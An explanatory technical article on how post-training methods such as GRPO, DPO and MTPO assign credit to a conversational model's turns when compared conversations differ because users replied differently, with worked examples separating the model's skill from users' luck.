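# Attributing credit when compared conversations diverge because of different user replies

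## Conversations as training data: model turns, user replies and preferences

Developers usually train conversational language models in two stages. The model first learns to predict text, and post-training then adjusts it towards the kind of replies people want. In much of post-training, the model produces several versions of something, a person or another program judges which is best, and an algorithm makes that version more probable. When the versions are single replies to the same question, the model wrote everything that differs between them. But in whole conversations, the user wrote about half of the text, so one conversation may be better because the model chose its words well or because the user happened to be easy to help. Working out how much each of the model's messages contributed to the result is a case of the credit assignment problem, an old question in reinforcement learning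 (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the results of its own actions).

Two customers of an internet provider each tell its support chat that their connection keeps dropping. The model gives both the same reply, asking whether this happens on every device or only one. The first customer answers that only the laptop loses its connection. The model explains how to reinstall the laptop's wireless driver, which fixes the problem, and the customer leaves satisfied. The second customer, who has already spent an hour on hold that day, complains about being asked a question instead of answering it. Without that information, the model can only send a general list of six things to try, and the customer closes the window without trying any of them.

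Anyone who compared the two finished chats would prefer the first, but the model's opening message was identical in both. Its second message was more useful in the first chat because the customer had supplied the missing fact. In the second chat the customer refused, and a general list may have been the best reply available. A method that reinforces whatever the model wrote in the first chat and discourages whatever it wrote in the second will make the model less likely to write such lists, because of one customer's refusal.

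A model turn is one message from the model, and it is the unit that receives credit, meaning a share of the outcome. The outcome is the score or success recorded for the finished conversation. A user reply is one message from the person or from a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. The model influences this reply but does not choose it. The history is everything said before a given model turn. A whole-conversation comparison, called a trajectory-level preference in the technical literature, judges which of two finished conversations is better without judging individual turns. Developers settle for these comparisons partly because success often shows only at the end.

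Different users can greatly change how often the same agent succeeds. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) ran one fixed agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, through the customer-service tasks of a benchmark called τ-bench and changed only who played the customer. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people, between 82.4% and 84.4% with three leading commercial models, and a little under half the time with two small pretrained models. These are differences between populations of users, not chance variation within one population. Impatience alone seems to have a smaller effect. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) reports that simulated users who grew angry at delays and failures reduced performance less than other difficult users did. GPT-4.1-mini's performance held steady, while the models that apologised most had larger drops. The effect of an impatient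 user therefore depends partly on how the model responds.

### The conversation as a decision process

A conversation has the structure of a decision process, in which one party makes a series of choices and each choice gets a response that party does not control. The first history, h, is the user's opening message. The model samples a turn m from its policy π(m | h), a probability distribution over next messages given the history. The user sends a reply u, which depends on h, m and things the transcript does not show, such as the user's mood. The history then grows to include m and u, and the cycle repeats until someone stops. The finished conversation receives an outcome R, for instance 1 if the problem was solved and 0 otherwise.

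Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the general formula for the probability of such a sequence. For a conversation it reads:

P(conversation) = P(opening) × π(m₁ | h₁) × P(u₁ | h₁, m₁) × π(m₂ | h₂) × P(u₂ | h₂, m₂) × …

Training can change the factors marked π but not the user's factors, P(u | h, m), although the model's choice of m determines which of the user's factors apply. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) treat the user as the transition function of the process, the rule that leads from one situation to the next. They argue that language models instructed to act as users make that rule nearly deterministic, whereas human users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and show frustration. They trained otherwise identical assistants against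 different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. Training against a role-playing simulator produced an assistant that people preferred to its starting version 51% of the time, no better than chance. Training against a simulator that had learned from real users' messages raised this to 58%.

The standard mathematics of post-training leaves out the user's factors. In the usual set-up, as Lambert explains, a prompt comes from a dataset, the model completes it, and the episode ends, so the completion has no effect on the next prompt. In real conversations, it does. *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), uses this difference to separate static tests from interactive tasks. In a static test, the model only writes the next message in a ready-made transcript, while in an interactive task its message changes what it will see later. The survey's first example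 is a clarifying question, which may reveal a missing constraint. Such a question is valuable almost entirely because of the reply it draws, so a method that considers only the question's own helpfulness will undervalue it.

Three quantities express the worth of a turn. The value of a history is the average outcome of conversations that continue from it:

V(h) = E[R | h].

The letter E stands for the expectation, an average over everything still open at that point: the model's next turns, the user's replies, and any facts about the user that the history does not reveal. The action value is the same average once the model has committed itself to a particular turn:

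Q(h, m) = E[R | h, m].

The advantage is the difference between them:

A(h, m) = Q(h, m) − V(h).

The advantage of a model turn is the expected outcome after the turn minus the expected outcome before the model chose it. A positive advantage means that the turn was better than the model's average turn in that position. Both expected outcomes, and therefore the advantage, depend on the policy, because the policy also governs the model's later turns. The advantage is a sensible definition of the credit a turn deserves because none of these quantities depends on how one particular conversation happened to end.

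### From outcomes to training signals

One way to turn judgements into training is through a reward model, a language model with an extra output that gives a text a single score. The usual version rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Under it, the probability that a judge prefers text X to text Y depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(X preferred to Y) = σ(r(X) − r(Y)),

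where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the scores until they fit a large set of recorded preferences as well as possible. Lambert notes that in multi-turn data raters normally give a preference only at the final prompt, in which case both candidate replies follow the same history. Whole-conversation comparisons give up that safeguard. The reward model then scores texts that include the user's own replies, and a warm thank-you at the end can raise the score whoever deserves the thanks.

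A policy-gradient method takes scores, from a reward model or from a direct check of success, and raises the probability of the model turns in high-scoring conversations. In the simplest form, the update follows the average over many sampled conversations of

R × [∇ log π(m₁ | h₁) + ∇ log π(m₂ | h₂) + …].

Moving the model's parameters in the direction ∇ log π(m | h) makes m more probable after h. Every turn in the conversation has the same multiplier, R. Replacing R with each turn's own advantage doesn't change the average update, and Lambert's textbook lists this as the choice with the lowest variance in theory, if the advantage is computed accurately. That is hard to do because nobody observes an advantage directly.

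Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came out of the Chinese company DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning, settles for something coarser. The model makes a group of G attempts from the same starting point, and each attempt's score counts relative to the group's average:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G.

(The original version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.) The literature also calls this number an advantage, which is confusing because it belongs to a whole attempt rather than a turn. For single replies the distinction hardly matters, because each attempt contains one turn and all the attempts answer the same prompt. In a conversation, only the first model turn of each attempt shares its history with the rest of the group. Later turns respond to whatever that attempt's user wrote. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *RTPO* that the number can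 then have the wrong sign for a particular turn.

Developers still use it in this form. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model to act as a clinical counsellor. Each training conversation starts from a history in their dataset. The model then alternates with a second language model, which writes the patient's messages, for up to four counsellor replies. A reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scores each reply in context. The training procedure averages these scores, compares the mean with those of the other conversations in the group, and applies the single resulting advantage to every word of every counsellor reply. If the second reply was poor but the patient still opened up and made the next two replies easy to write well, the poor reply gets the same push as the good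 ones. Averaging discards the information that the separate scores carry about single turns, although those scores are not themselves advantages, because they don't count a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation.

Outside chat, *OpenWebRL* (2026), a method for training agents that operate websites, also gives every turn of an attempt the same group-relative advantage. An exception is *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), which computes a separate advantage for each turn.

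Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and, in its basic form, without fresh conversations. It works from recorded pairs, each with a winner W and a loser L, and minimises

−log σ( β × [log(π(W) / π₀(W)) − log(π(L) / π₀(L))] ),

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model and β sets how closely the policy must stay to it. In plain words, the policy should come to favour the winner over the loser more strongly than the starting model did. For a conversation, log π(W) is a sum over the model turns in W. Apply this to the two support chats and the shared opening question drops out, because it adds the same amount on both sides. The whole weight of the comparison lands on the two second messages: the driver instructions become more probable after a cooperative reply, and the general list becomes less probable after a refusal. The derivation behind DPO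 also takes for granted that the model wrote all of the text under comparison, and where users wrote part of it at random the result can be biased.

### Why masking the user's words does not remove the user

These methods exclude the user's words from the loss (the quantity that training minimises), but that alone does not account for the effect of the user's replies. The exclusion is called masking. The training code multiplies the loss for each token, a word or piece of a word, by 1 if the model wrote it and by 0 if the user did. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* explains that this is done to optimise the policy only on its own outputs. Without the mask, the model would also learn to write like a user.

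Taking the logarithm of a conversation's probability turns the product into a sum of the model's terms and the user's terms. The user's terms do not contain the model's parameters, so they vanish when we differentiate with respect to those parameters, leaving only the terms ∇ log π(m | h). But these terms are multiplied by R, the outcome of the whole conversation, which the user's replies helped to produce. In the second support chat, the remark about the quiz contributes nothing to the loss as text, but it may well have changed R from 1 to 0. R multiplies the gradient term for every word the model wrote, including the words of a question it asked before the remark.

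User replies also affect training in a second way, by determining the situations in which the model practises its later turns. Phan and colleagues keep user messages out of the loss but leave them in the history, as any sensible method must, since the model has to read what it is replying to. Masking determines which words the model learns to produce, but it does not establish how much of the outcome those words caused.

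### A running example

A small example shows the size of the problem. A user is patient or impatient, with probability 1/2 each, and nothing in the opening message shows which. The model's only choice is whether to ask a clarifying question or answer at once in its first turn. The conversation then succeeds or fails at the following rates, which are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| First model turn | Patient user | Impatient user | Average |
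|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Answer | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Assigning a user's temperament at random has a precedent in actual training. One of the simulators that Suh and colleagues used for training drew a random persona for each conversation, and the pool included an impatient user who expects fast, to-the-point answers.

Asking is better here for both kinds of user. The right-hand column gives the two action values at the first turn, when nothing in the conversation yet shows which kind of user is present. If the policy currently asks half the time, the value of the opening history is 0.6, the advantage of asking is +0.1 and that of answering is −0.1. If the policy already asks every time, the value rises to 0.7 and the advantage of asking falls to zero, because advantage is measured relative to the policy's average. In both cases, the action value of asking is the same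 and exceeds that of answering by 0.2.

Suppose GRPO trains on a large group of these conversations, and the policy asks the question in half of them. The group's average reward is about 0.6, so every success gets a multiplier of about +0.4 and every failure one of about −0.6. Three in ten of the conversations that began with the question fail, and each of these failures makes the policy less likely to ask, even though asking is the better choice. Half of the conversations that began with an immediate answer succeed, which makes the policy more likely to answer immediately.

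Pairwise comparisons have the same problem. Suppose a rater compares an "ask" conversation with an "answer" conversation, each with a separately drawn user, and prefers whichever succeeded. Asking wins when it succeeds and the immediate answer fails, which has probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Answering immediately wins with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The remaining half of the pairs are ties, because both conversations succeed or both fail. So 0.15 out of 0.50, or 30%, of the preferences favour the worse choice, even though the rater correctly picked the better conversation each time.

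The wrong-way pairs are not spread evenly over the users:

| User who got the question | User who got the answer | "Ask" wins | "Answer" wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Patient | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.185 |
| Patient | Impatient | 0.180 | 0.005 | 0.065 |
| Impatient | Patient | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.125 |
| Impatient | Impatient | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| All pairs | | 0.350 | 0.150 | 0.500 |

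Two thirds of the preferences for the worse choice, 0.10 out of 0.15, come from the row in which an impatient user got the question and a patient user got the immediate answer. This combination occurs in a quarter of all pairs, and when it produces a preference, the worse choice wins four times as often as the better one. The immediate answer also wins some of the pairs in which both users are patient or both are impatient, because temperament does not fully determine how a conversation goes.

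## What a comparison can measure: the effect of a message, a model or a whole conversation

In the running example, 35 pairs in every 100 favour the clarifying question and 15 favour the immediate answer. The difference, 20 in 100, is also the gap between the two success rates, 0.7 and 0.5. The match holds for any such numbers. If asking succeeds with probability p and answering with probability q, and each conversation has its own independently drawn user, then

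P(asking wins) − P(answering wins) = p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q.

A single pair of conversations often makes the worse choice look better, but the average over many pairs gives the correct effect of asking a question instead of answering at once. This holds only for the opening turn, because the compared conversations no longer share a history afterward.

Political scientists have met the same problem in experiments with chatbots. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) distinguish nine quantities that a researcher might want to measure. In their example, a researcher studies whether incivility changes people's attitudes to democratic institutions by randomly assigning participants to a civil or an uncivil chatbot. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll both get the uncivil one, which opens both conversations identically. The therapist soon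 steers the exchange towards civility, so the transcript contains little rudeness. The troll replies with an insult, and the exchange grows more hostile. Although the chatbots were assigned at random, the two conversations differed because of who the participants were, and the same traits probably also affect their attitudes to democratic institutions.

Three of the nine quantities matter for training. Y(x) is the outcome a user would have under x, whether or not x happens. Statisticians call this a potential outcome.

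| Effect of | Definition | Question |
|---|---|---|
| A policy | E[Y(π) − Y(π′)] | What changes if the developer deploys π instead of π′? |
| A message | E[Y(h, m) − Y(h, m′)] | What changes if the model writes m instead of m′ after history h? |
| A conversation | E[Y(c) − Y(c′)] | What changes if the user has conversation c instead of c′? |

The effect of a message is the difference between two action values, Q(h, m) − Q(h, m′), provided that the same policy writes the rest of the conversation.

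### Deploying one policy instead of another

A randomised experiment measures the effect of a policy directly. The experimenter assigns users to policies by chance, so the two groups do not differ systematically, and gives each policy a non-zero probability (positivity). Each policy must be well defined, so that the recorded outcome of a user who got π is Y(π) (consistency), and one user's assignment must not affect another user's outcome. Fresh and Shin add a condition specific to conversations: the system must not carry what it learns from one user into conversations with the next. A chatbot with memory shared across users, or one that its developer updates halfway through the experiment, would violate this condition. When all these conditions hold, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the effect.

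Suppose one conversation uses policy π and the other uses π′, each with a user drawn at random from the same population. The pair is one observation from such an experiment, and it doesn't matter if one user was patient and the other was not. It takes many pairs, however. If each pair in the running example counts as +1, 0 or −1, the expected difference of 0.2 reaches twice its standard error only after 46 pairs.

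However, the result describes the combined effect of everything the policy does. Fresh and Shin point out that a chatbot instructed to be civil may also seem more expert and hold people in longer conversations, and any of these could have changed the outcome. This may not matter to someone choosing between two finished models, but it matters in training, where the goal is to find which of the messages sampled from the policy it should write more often. In much of training, the same policy also writes both conversations, so the policy effect is zero by construction.

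### Changing one message

Measuring the effect of a message requires three conditions of its own. First, given the conversation history, the choice of message must be as good as random, meaning that nothing influences both the choice and the outcome except through what the analyst holds fixed. Second, each message must have a nonzero probability of following that history. Third, sending a given message after a given history must amount to the same intervention every time. Fresh and Shin illustrate the third condition with a chatbot that tells two people it understands their concern about democratic institutions. The sentence sounds sincere after a long, respectful exchange but sarcastic after a string of dismissive replies.

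If the choice is not as good as random, the difference that an analyst observes after history h contains a bias:

bias = (E[Y(h, m) | h, model wrote m] − E[Y(h, m) | h]) − (E[Y(h, m′) | h, model wrote m′] − E[Y(h, m′) | h]).

The first bracket is how much better users who received m would do with m than users in general would at that point. The second is the same difference for m′. Both are zero when the model's choice carries no information about the user beyond what the history contains.

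Fresh and Shin doubt that ordinary conversational data meet this condition, because a transcript may not capture a person's engagement or evolving beliefs. Their doubt seems too strong for messages that a language model writes. The user's temperament can affect a sample from π(m | h) only through h, so two samples after the same h differ only by the model's random draw. Fresh and Shin's definition of a policy implies this, and they recommend randomising the message at a chosen turn for the same reason. The condition fails when the analyst holds fixed less than the model's full input, for instance only a summary of the history, or a transcript without the notes that the system kept from earlier chats.

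The harder obstacle is that the same history almost never occurs twice. In the two support chats, the model's second messages followed different replies. Their results are therefore Y(h, m) and Y(h′, m′). Both the history and the message differ, so the effects of the two changes cannot be separated from this pair alone. Li and colleagues judge whether a comparison is valid for a given turn by whether the attempts share a history. They show that when the histories differ, the score of a whole attempt mixes the turn's own advantage with the effect of the situation that earlier turns produced and with later chance events. Developers can make the missing comparison by generating several continuations from one history, but this requires extra conversations.

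### Having had this conversation instead of that one

Estimating the effect of a whole conversation from recorded ones requires the strongest assumption of the three. Users' potential outcomes would have to be independent of which conversation they had, as if finished transcripts had been assigned at random. Fresh and Shin argue that this assumption fails because the user helped write the transcript, so it is both a treatment and evidence of what kind of person received it.

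In the running example, among conversations that begin with the clarifying question, 64% of the successes involve a patient user (0.45 out of 0.70), compared with 17% of the failures (0.05 out of 0.30). If a success is compared with a failure, the two users probably differ in temperament, even though the model opened both conversations with the same question.

It is also unclear what the effect would mean. Giving the second support customer the first customer's conversation would require making the second customer reply that only the laptop loses its connection, when every device in the house may be losing it. Fresh and Shin note that such counterfactuals can be ill-posed as well as unobserved.

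A judge who scores only the text can calculate the difference between two transcripts' scores directly, without having to estimate it. But a model and two users wrote those transcripts together, so attributing the difference to the model requires a further argument about who was responsible for it. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) makes the same complaint about training emotional-support chat models on comparisons of entire dialogues, which identify the better dialogue but not which decision along the way made it better.

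### Why a rater might need to see everything

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case for judging whole conversations. Suppose a rater must choose between a direct answer and a request for more details. A chatbot should usually answer directly. If it lacks the information to answer well, asking may be better, but the rater can't tell without seeing how the user reacts to the question and what the chatbot then does with the reply. The paper's other example is a seller who names a very high price. The move looks bad on its own, but it may be part of a strategy that raises the final price.

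In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspected that training on the usual labels discouraged models from asking questions. They argued that annotators who see only the conversation so far will tend to prefer a complete but presumptuous answer to an incomplete clarifying question. They took factual questions with several legitimate readings and simulated one user for each reading. Each user replied to the clarifying question, and the model then answered. The clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted, a direct answer's score was the share it satisfied straight away, and ties went to the direct answer. Compared with training on ordinary labels, training on the resulting preferences improved F1, a measure of how well the model's answers matched the set of expected ones, by 4–5% across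 three base models with seven or eight billion parameters. It also made a model 3% more accurate at deciding when to ask a question.

This supports Shani and colleagues on the need to look ahead. It doesn't support comparing conversations with different users, because Zhang and colleagues held the history fixed, varied the message and averaged over the same set of users for every candidate. That is very nearly the definition of a message's effect, and it lets a label take account of what follows without leaving the choice of user to chance.

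Final-turn labels also have a drawback as training data for judges. *MUSIC* (2025) reports that standard preference datasets mostly contrast two versions of the last turn, which makes it harder for reward models to learn to assess a whole conversation. To address this, it adds synthetic pairs that differ across several turns.

### A rival that starts from the beginning

Shani and colleagues call their algorithm Multi-turn Preference Optimization, or MTPO. It has no reward model of the Bradley–Terry kind. Instead, a preference model reads two finished conversations, C and C′, and outputs the probability P(C ≻ C′) that a judge would prefer C. From this Shani and colleagues build an action value:

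Q(h, m) = E[ P(C ≻ C′) | h, m ].

Here C is a conversation that has reached history h, continues with message m and then follows the current policy to the end. C′ is a complete conversation by a rival policy, starting from the opening prompt rather than from h. The full definition also subtracts a penalty for straying from a reference model. In MTPO the rival is the current policy, so the model learns from comparisons between its own conversations.

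Shani and colleagues start the rival at the beginning, a choice they admit looks peculiar, because a good policy should beat every alternative, including those that would never have reached situation h. Suppose a dealer has already insulted the customer. Comparing the possible next sentences with each other would show which apology works best. Comparing them with fresh conversations would also show that even the best apology leaves the dealer worse off than if the dealer had not insulted the customer.

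In the running example, suppose the policy asks a question half the time and answers the other half, so that a rival conversation succeeds with probability 0.6. If a tie counts as half a win, the action value of asking is 0.55 and that of answering is 0.45. Suppose also that the user's reply to the question reveals their temperament. The value of the new history is then 0.65 with a patient user and 0.45 with an impatient one, before the model writes anything more. An algorithm that used these values directly as credit would reward the model's next message for the user's patience. MTPO instead uses the advantage, which is the action value minus V(h), the value of the history at which the model chose its message. A second trained network estimates V(h). Both values are measured against the same rival, so the point where the rival started does not distort the advantage. An algorithm can therefore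 learn from whole-conversation labels without reinforcing every turn in the winning conversation equally.

Shani and colleagues also prove a formula that connects the effect of a policy with the effects of messages. Leaving out the penalty terms, for policies π and π′ and a common rival ρ,

P(π ≻ ρ) − P(π′ ≻ ρ) = E[ Σₜ Σₘ (π(m | hₜ) − π′(m | hₜ)) × Q(hₜ, m) ].

The expectation is over conversations that π′ produces, and Q assumes that π takes over after message m. At each turn, we measure how differently the two policies would choose, weight each message by its action value, and add up the results. The overall advantage of one policy over another is therefore a sum of local differences between messages at shared histories, which lets MTPO improve the policy one history at a time. Shani and colleagues prove that, with exact action values for every history, MTPO converges to a Nash equilibrium,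 here a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time once the penalty is included. Real conversations have far too many histories for exact values, so in practice the networks have to approximate them.

### What the experiments found

To test the method, Shani and colleagues built a setting called Education Dialogue, in which one language model teaches a topic to another that plays a student. Students differ in how they like to learn, for example through discussion or hands-on activities, and the teacher isn't told what the student prefers. A student who dislikes the teaching method may become rude, anxious or disengaged, or may adapt. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences between conversations. The results date from 2024 and come from T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters, which were small even then.

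The baselines used two kinds of labels for single turns. For one, the judge saw two possible replies and predicted which would lead to a better lesson. For the other, the experimenters continued the conversation from each reply and the judge compared the completed lessons. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, as judged by a smaller model, Flan-T5 XL. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) here means training with a Bradley–Terry reward model. MTPO-τ is a variant of MTPO that plays against a blend of the current policy and the reference model.

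| Method | Against a supervised model | Against RLHF on predicted single-turn labels |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, judge predicts from single turns | 83.6% | – |
| RLHF, judge sees continuations of single turns | 80.3% | 48.5% |
| RLHF on whole conversations | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| MTPO | 90.9% | 60.8% |
| MTPO-τ | 90.7% | 64.6% |

The two versions of MTPO take the top two places in both columns. The evidence for whole-conversation labels themselves is more mixed. RLHF on whole conversations beats both single-turn versions head to head, but it wins less often than either of them against the supervised model. The gaps were much larger with the 3-billion-parameter models and Gemini Ultra as judge, where MTPO-τ won 86.1% of comparisons with whole-conversation RLHF and at least 93% with single-turn RLHF.

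The labels in the second row come from comparing continuations of a shared history, which isolates a message's effect, but they did no better than the judge's predictions. Shani and colleagues suggest that the labels went out of date as the policy changed during training, and that local comparisons never set a conversation against ones that took another path. Both explanations are plausible, but the multi-turn methods also used a different training procedure, which kept updating its value estimates, so the experiment can't show that comparing conversations with separate histories is better in itself.

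Another difficulty is that the judge's instructions define a good lesson partly by whether the student feels comfortable asking questions when something is unclear, offering ideas and disagreeing politely. A teacher can encourage this, but some students would be comfortable without encouragement, and the label for a single pair does not distinguish between these cases.

In the second setting, Car Dealer, a model tries to sell a car for as much as possible, so results can be checked against the sale price. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the sale price reached an average reward of 58.4. MTPO, trained only on which of two conversations had the better result, reached 57.1. When both the reward model and the preference model had to be learned from recorded preferences, MTPO reached 58.6 and RLHF 53.2. Training on comparisons between separately generated conversations therefore worked nearly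 as well as training on the prices themselves, even though the simulated customer's replies could differ within each pair.

### What averaging has to do

Shani and colleagues are right that the worth of a message depends on what follows it. Their Car Dealer result also supports the arithmetic at the start of this section, which showed that over enough pairs, differences between users cancel and the better policy comes out ahead. Their method divides credit among messages using a learned value network, which estimates the typical outcome from each conversation history based on many unrelated conversations. If the network misestimates the value of a patient user reply, the error goes into the credit for the next message. The experiments measured how often the finished policies won, but did not check whether individual messages received the right credit.

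Later work has tried to evaluate individual turns. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) derives a reward for each turn from the outcomes of whole conversations, and had three human experts pick out the best and worst turns in each conversation. It also reports that two versions of the method, trained from different random starting points, largely agreed on how to rank turns, and takes this as a sign that the rewards reflect meaning rather than chance. Such agreement rules out some accidents of training but not a shared mistake, since both versions could have learned that messages to cooperative users tend to precede success.

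## Dividing one conversation's result into skill and luck

The expected outcome of a conversation moves with every message, and its movements show where the result came from. It starts at V(h₁). The model's first turn moves it to Q(h₁, m₁), and this move is the turn's advantage. The user's reply then moves it again, to V(h₂). This second kind of move is luck:

Lₜ = V(hₜ₊₁) − Q(hₜ, mₜ).

After the last model turn, the luck term is R minus the final action value. It covers the user's closing reply and anything else outside the model that decides the outcome. If we add up all the moves, every intermediate expectation appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

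R = V(h₁) + Σₜ A(hₜ, mₜ) + Σₜ Lₜ.

In each conversation, not only on average, the outcome equals the expected outcome at the start, plus skill, plus luck. This holds even if the values used for V and Q are wrong, because they cancel, so a correct sum is no evidence that the split between skill and luck is correct.

With the true values, luck averages zero. The action value of a message is the average value of the histories it can lead to, weighted by the probability of each reply:

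Q(h, m) = Σᵤ P(u | h, m) × V(h, m, u).

Replies that leave the conversation better off than average cancel out those that leave it worse off, so luck averages zero over the replies the user might have given. Advantages also average zero over the turns the policy might have written. Q already includes the model's influence on the user. If a curt message makes angry replies more likely, the expected damage lowers the message's advantage, and only whether this particular user got angry counts as luck.

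### The running example, one conversation at a time

Suppose again that the model asks its clarifying question half the time, so that the starting value is 0.6, and that the user's first reply reveals their temperament. Eight kinds of conversation are possible:

| Conversation | Probability | Start | Model turn | User's reply | Later draws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, patient, success | 0.225 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 | 1 |
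| Ask, patient, failure | 0.025 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Ask, impatient, success | 0.125 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.5 | 1 |
| Ask, impatient, failure | 0.125 | 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Answer, patient, success | 0.200 | 0.6 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | 1 |
| Answer, patient, failure | 0.050 | 0.6 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Answer, impatient, success | 0.050 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.8 | 1 |
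| Answer, impatient, failure | 0.200 | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |

The conversation "answer, patient, success" scores one point higher than "ask, impatient, failure", even though answering is the worse choice. The model's choices contributed −0.2 to that margin, the users' temperaments +0.5 and the later draws +0.7.

The model's choice explains only about 4% of the variance in outcomes. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total of 0.240, with 0.010 from the model turn, 0.065 from the reply and 0.165 from the later draws. Luck also doesn't average zero among conversations selected by their results. In the average successful conversation here, luck accounts for 0.38 of the 0.40 surplus over the starting value, and the model's choice accounts for 0.02.

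The table also shows a problem with scoring a turn by how much the conversation improved across a whole exchange. When the model asks and an impatient user replies, the value of the history falls from 0.6 to 0.5. Asking was the better choice, but it scores −0.1, which is the sum of +0.1 from skill and −0.2 from luck. Separating the two requires an estimate of the expected outcome after the model has written its message and before the user has answered.

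### Learning both parts from experience

*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) derives the identity for reinforcement learning in general. It begins with two people who each buy a lottery ticket and pick their favourite numbers, and one of them wins a million dollars. Both choices had the same expected value, so the difference between the results is luck. For longer sequences of decisions, the paper treats the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary second player, nature, whose policy never changes. A luck term is then nature's advantage, defined in the same way as the agent's.

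Their method learns estimates of all three parts together. In the notation used here, it minimises the average of

(R − V̂(h₁) − Σₜ Â(hₜ, mₜ) − Σₜ L̂(hₜ, mₜ, uₜ))²

over recorded episodes. Many different splits would fit equally well, so two constraints pin down the right one. In every situation, Â must average zero over the actions the policy might take, and after every action, L̂ must average zero over what the environment might do next. Pan and Schölkopf prove that the true values are then the only solution, provided that every possible transition has some chance of appearing in the data.

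The constraint on Â is easy to impose because the agent's probabilities are known, so one can subtract the average. The constraint on L̂ requires the probability of every possible next situation, which an agent usually doesn't have. Pan and Schölkopf therefore train an auxiliary network that sorts transitions into 16 discrete codes, which roughly represent nature's moves. The network predicts each code's probability before the transition and again after seeing it. The luck estimate is the average worth of the codes under the later prediction minus their average worth under the earlier one.

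They tested this on MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with 20 random seeds per setting. The table gives mean scores when each update spanned 32 steps of play. Tree Backup is an older method that, like theirs, doesn't require knowing the policy that collected the data.

| Game | Random transitions? | Neither correction | Skill only | Skill and luck | Tree Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
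| Asterix | Yes | 2.0 | 215.4 | 268.9 | 39.0 |
| Freeway | Yes | 8.2 | 58.8 | 62.9 | 5.1 |
| Seaquest | Yes | 4.0 | 821.6 | 1,225.3 | 266.2 |
| Breakout | No | 3,179 | 8,120 | 7,372 | 10,140 |
| Space Invaders | No | 308 | 12,560 | 14,970 | 17,374 |

Modelling luck helped in all three games with random transitions, most of all in Seaquest. Breakout and Space Invaders have deterministic transitions. Modelling luck made no clear difference in Breakout, as one would expect, but it still raised the score in Space Invaders. Pan and Schölkopf suspect this is because the agent can't see the full state of the game, so hidden facts look like chance. A user's mood would look like chance to a model for the same reason.

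Leaving out the luck term can also give a wrong estimate of a policy's value when the data come from a different policy, such as an earlier version of the model. In a small example from Pan and Schölkopf, the agent reaches a choice only half the time, then gets a reward of 1 for one action and 0 for the other. A policy that picks the good action 90% of the time is worth 0.45. If the data come from a policy that picked it half the time, their formula for the method without luck terms gives 0.34, however much data there is.

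These results support the idea, but the experiments measured how well the trained agents played, not whether the luck estimates were accurate. The auxiliary network also raised training time from about 2 hours to about 15. A MinAtar screen is a small grid of binary images, whereas nature's move in a conversation is the user's written message. Sixteen codes might capture that a user refused to answer a question, but probably not which missing fact a user supplied.

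### Subtracting luck in poker

Well before this, poker researchers separated skill from luck so they could tell which player was better without playing hundreds of thousands of hands. They use a control variate, which is a quantity with a known average, and subtract from each result a multiple of its deviation from that average. This doesn't change the expected result, and the best multiple reduces the variance to a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original, where ρ is the correlation between the control variate and the result.

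In *AIVAT* (2017), Burch, Schmid and colleagues built such a quantity from a value function v, a rough estimate of how good each position is. For every random event in a hand, they add

Σₐ p(a) × v(a) − v(what happened)

to the player's winnings, where p(a) is the probability of each possible event. A good card brings a negative correction and a bad card a positive one. Burch and colleagues prove that the corrected result is unbiased for any fixed value function, because the correction averages zero whatever v is.

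In the running example, conversations in which the model asks succeed 70% of the time. If an analyst values a patient reply at 0.8 and an impatient one at 0.2, when the true values are 0.9 and 0.5, the corrections are −0.3 for patient users and +0.3 for impatient ones. Corrected results then average 0.6 and 0.8 in the two groups, and the overall average is still correct at 0.7. The variance falls from 0.21 to 0.18, compared with 0.17 if the analyst uses the true values. If the analyst swaps the two estimates, the overall average is still 0.7, but the variance rises to 0.42, double the uncorrected variance.

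Wrong probabilities, however, bias the corrected results, and more data won't remove the bias. Suppose the analyst has the true values but assumes that half of the users are patient, when in fact 70% are. Asking has a true success rate of 0.78, but the corrected results average 0.70, which would be the success rate if half of the users were patient.

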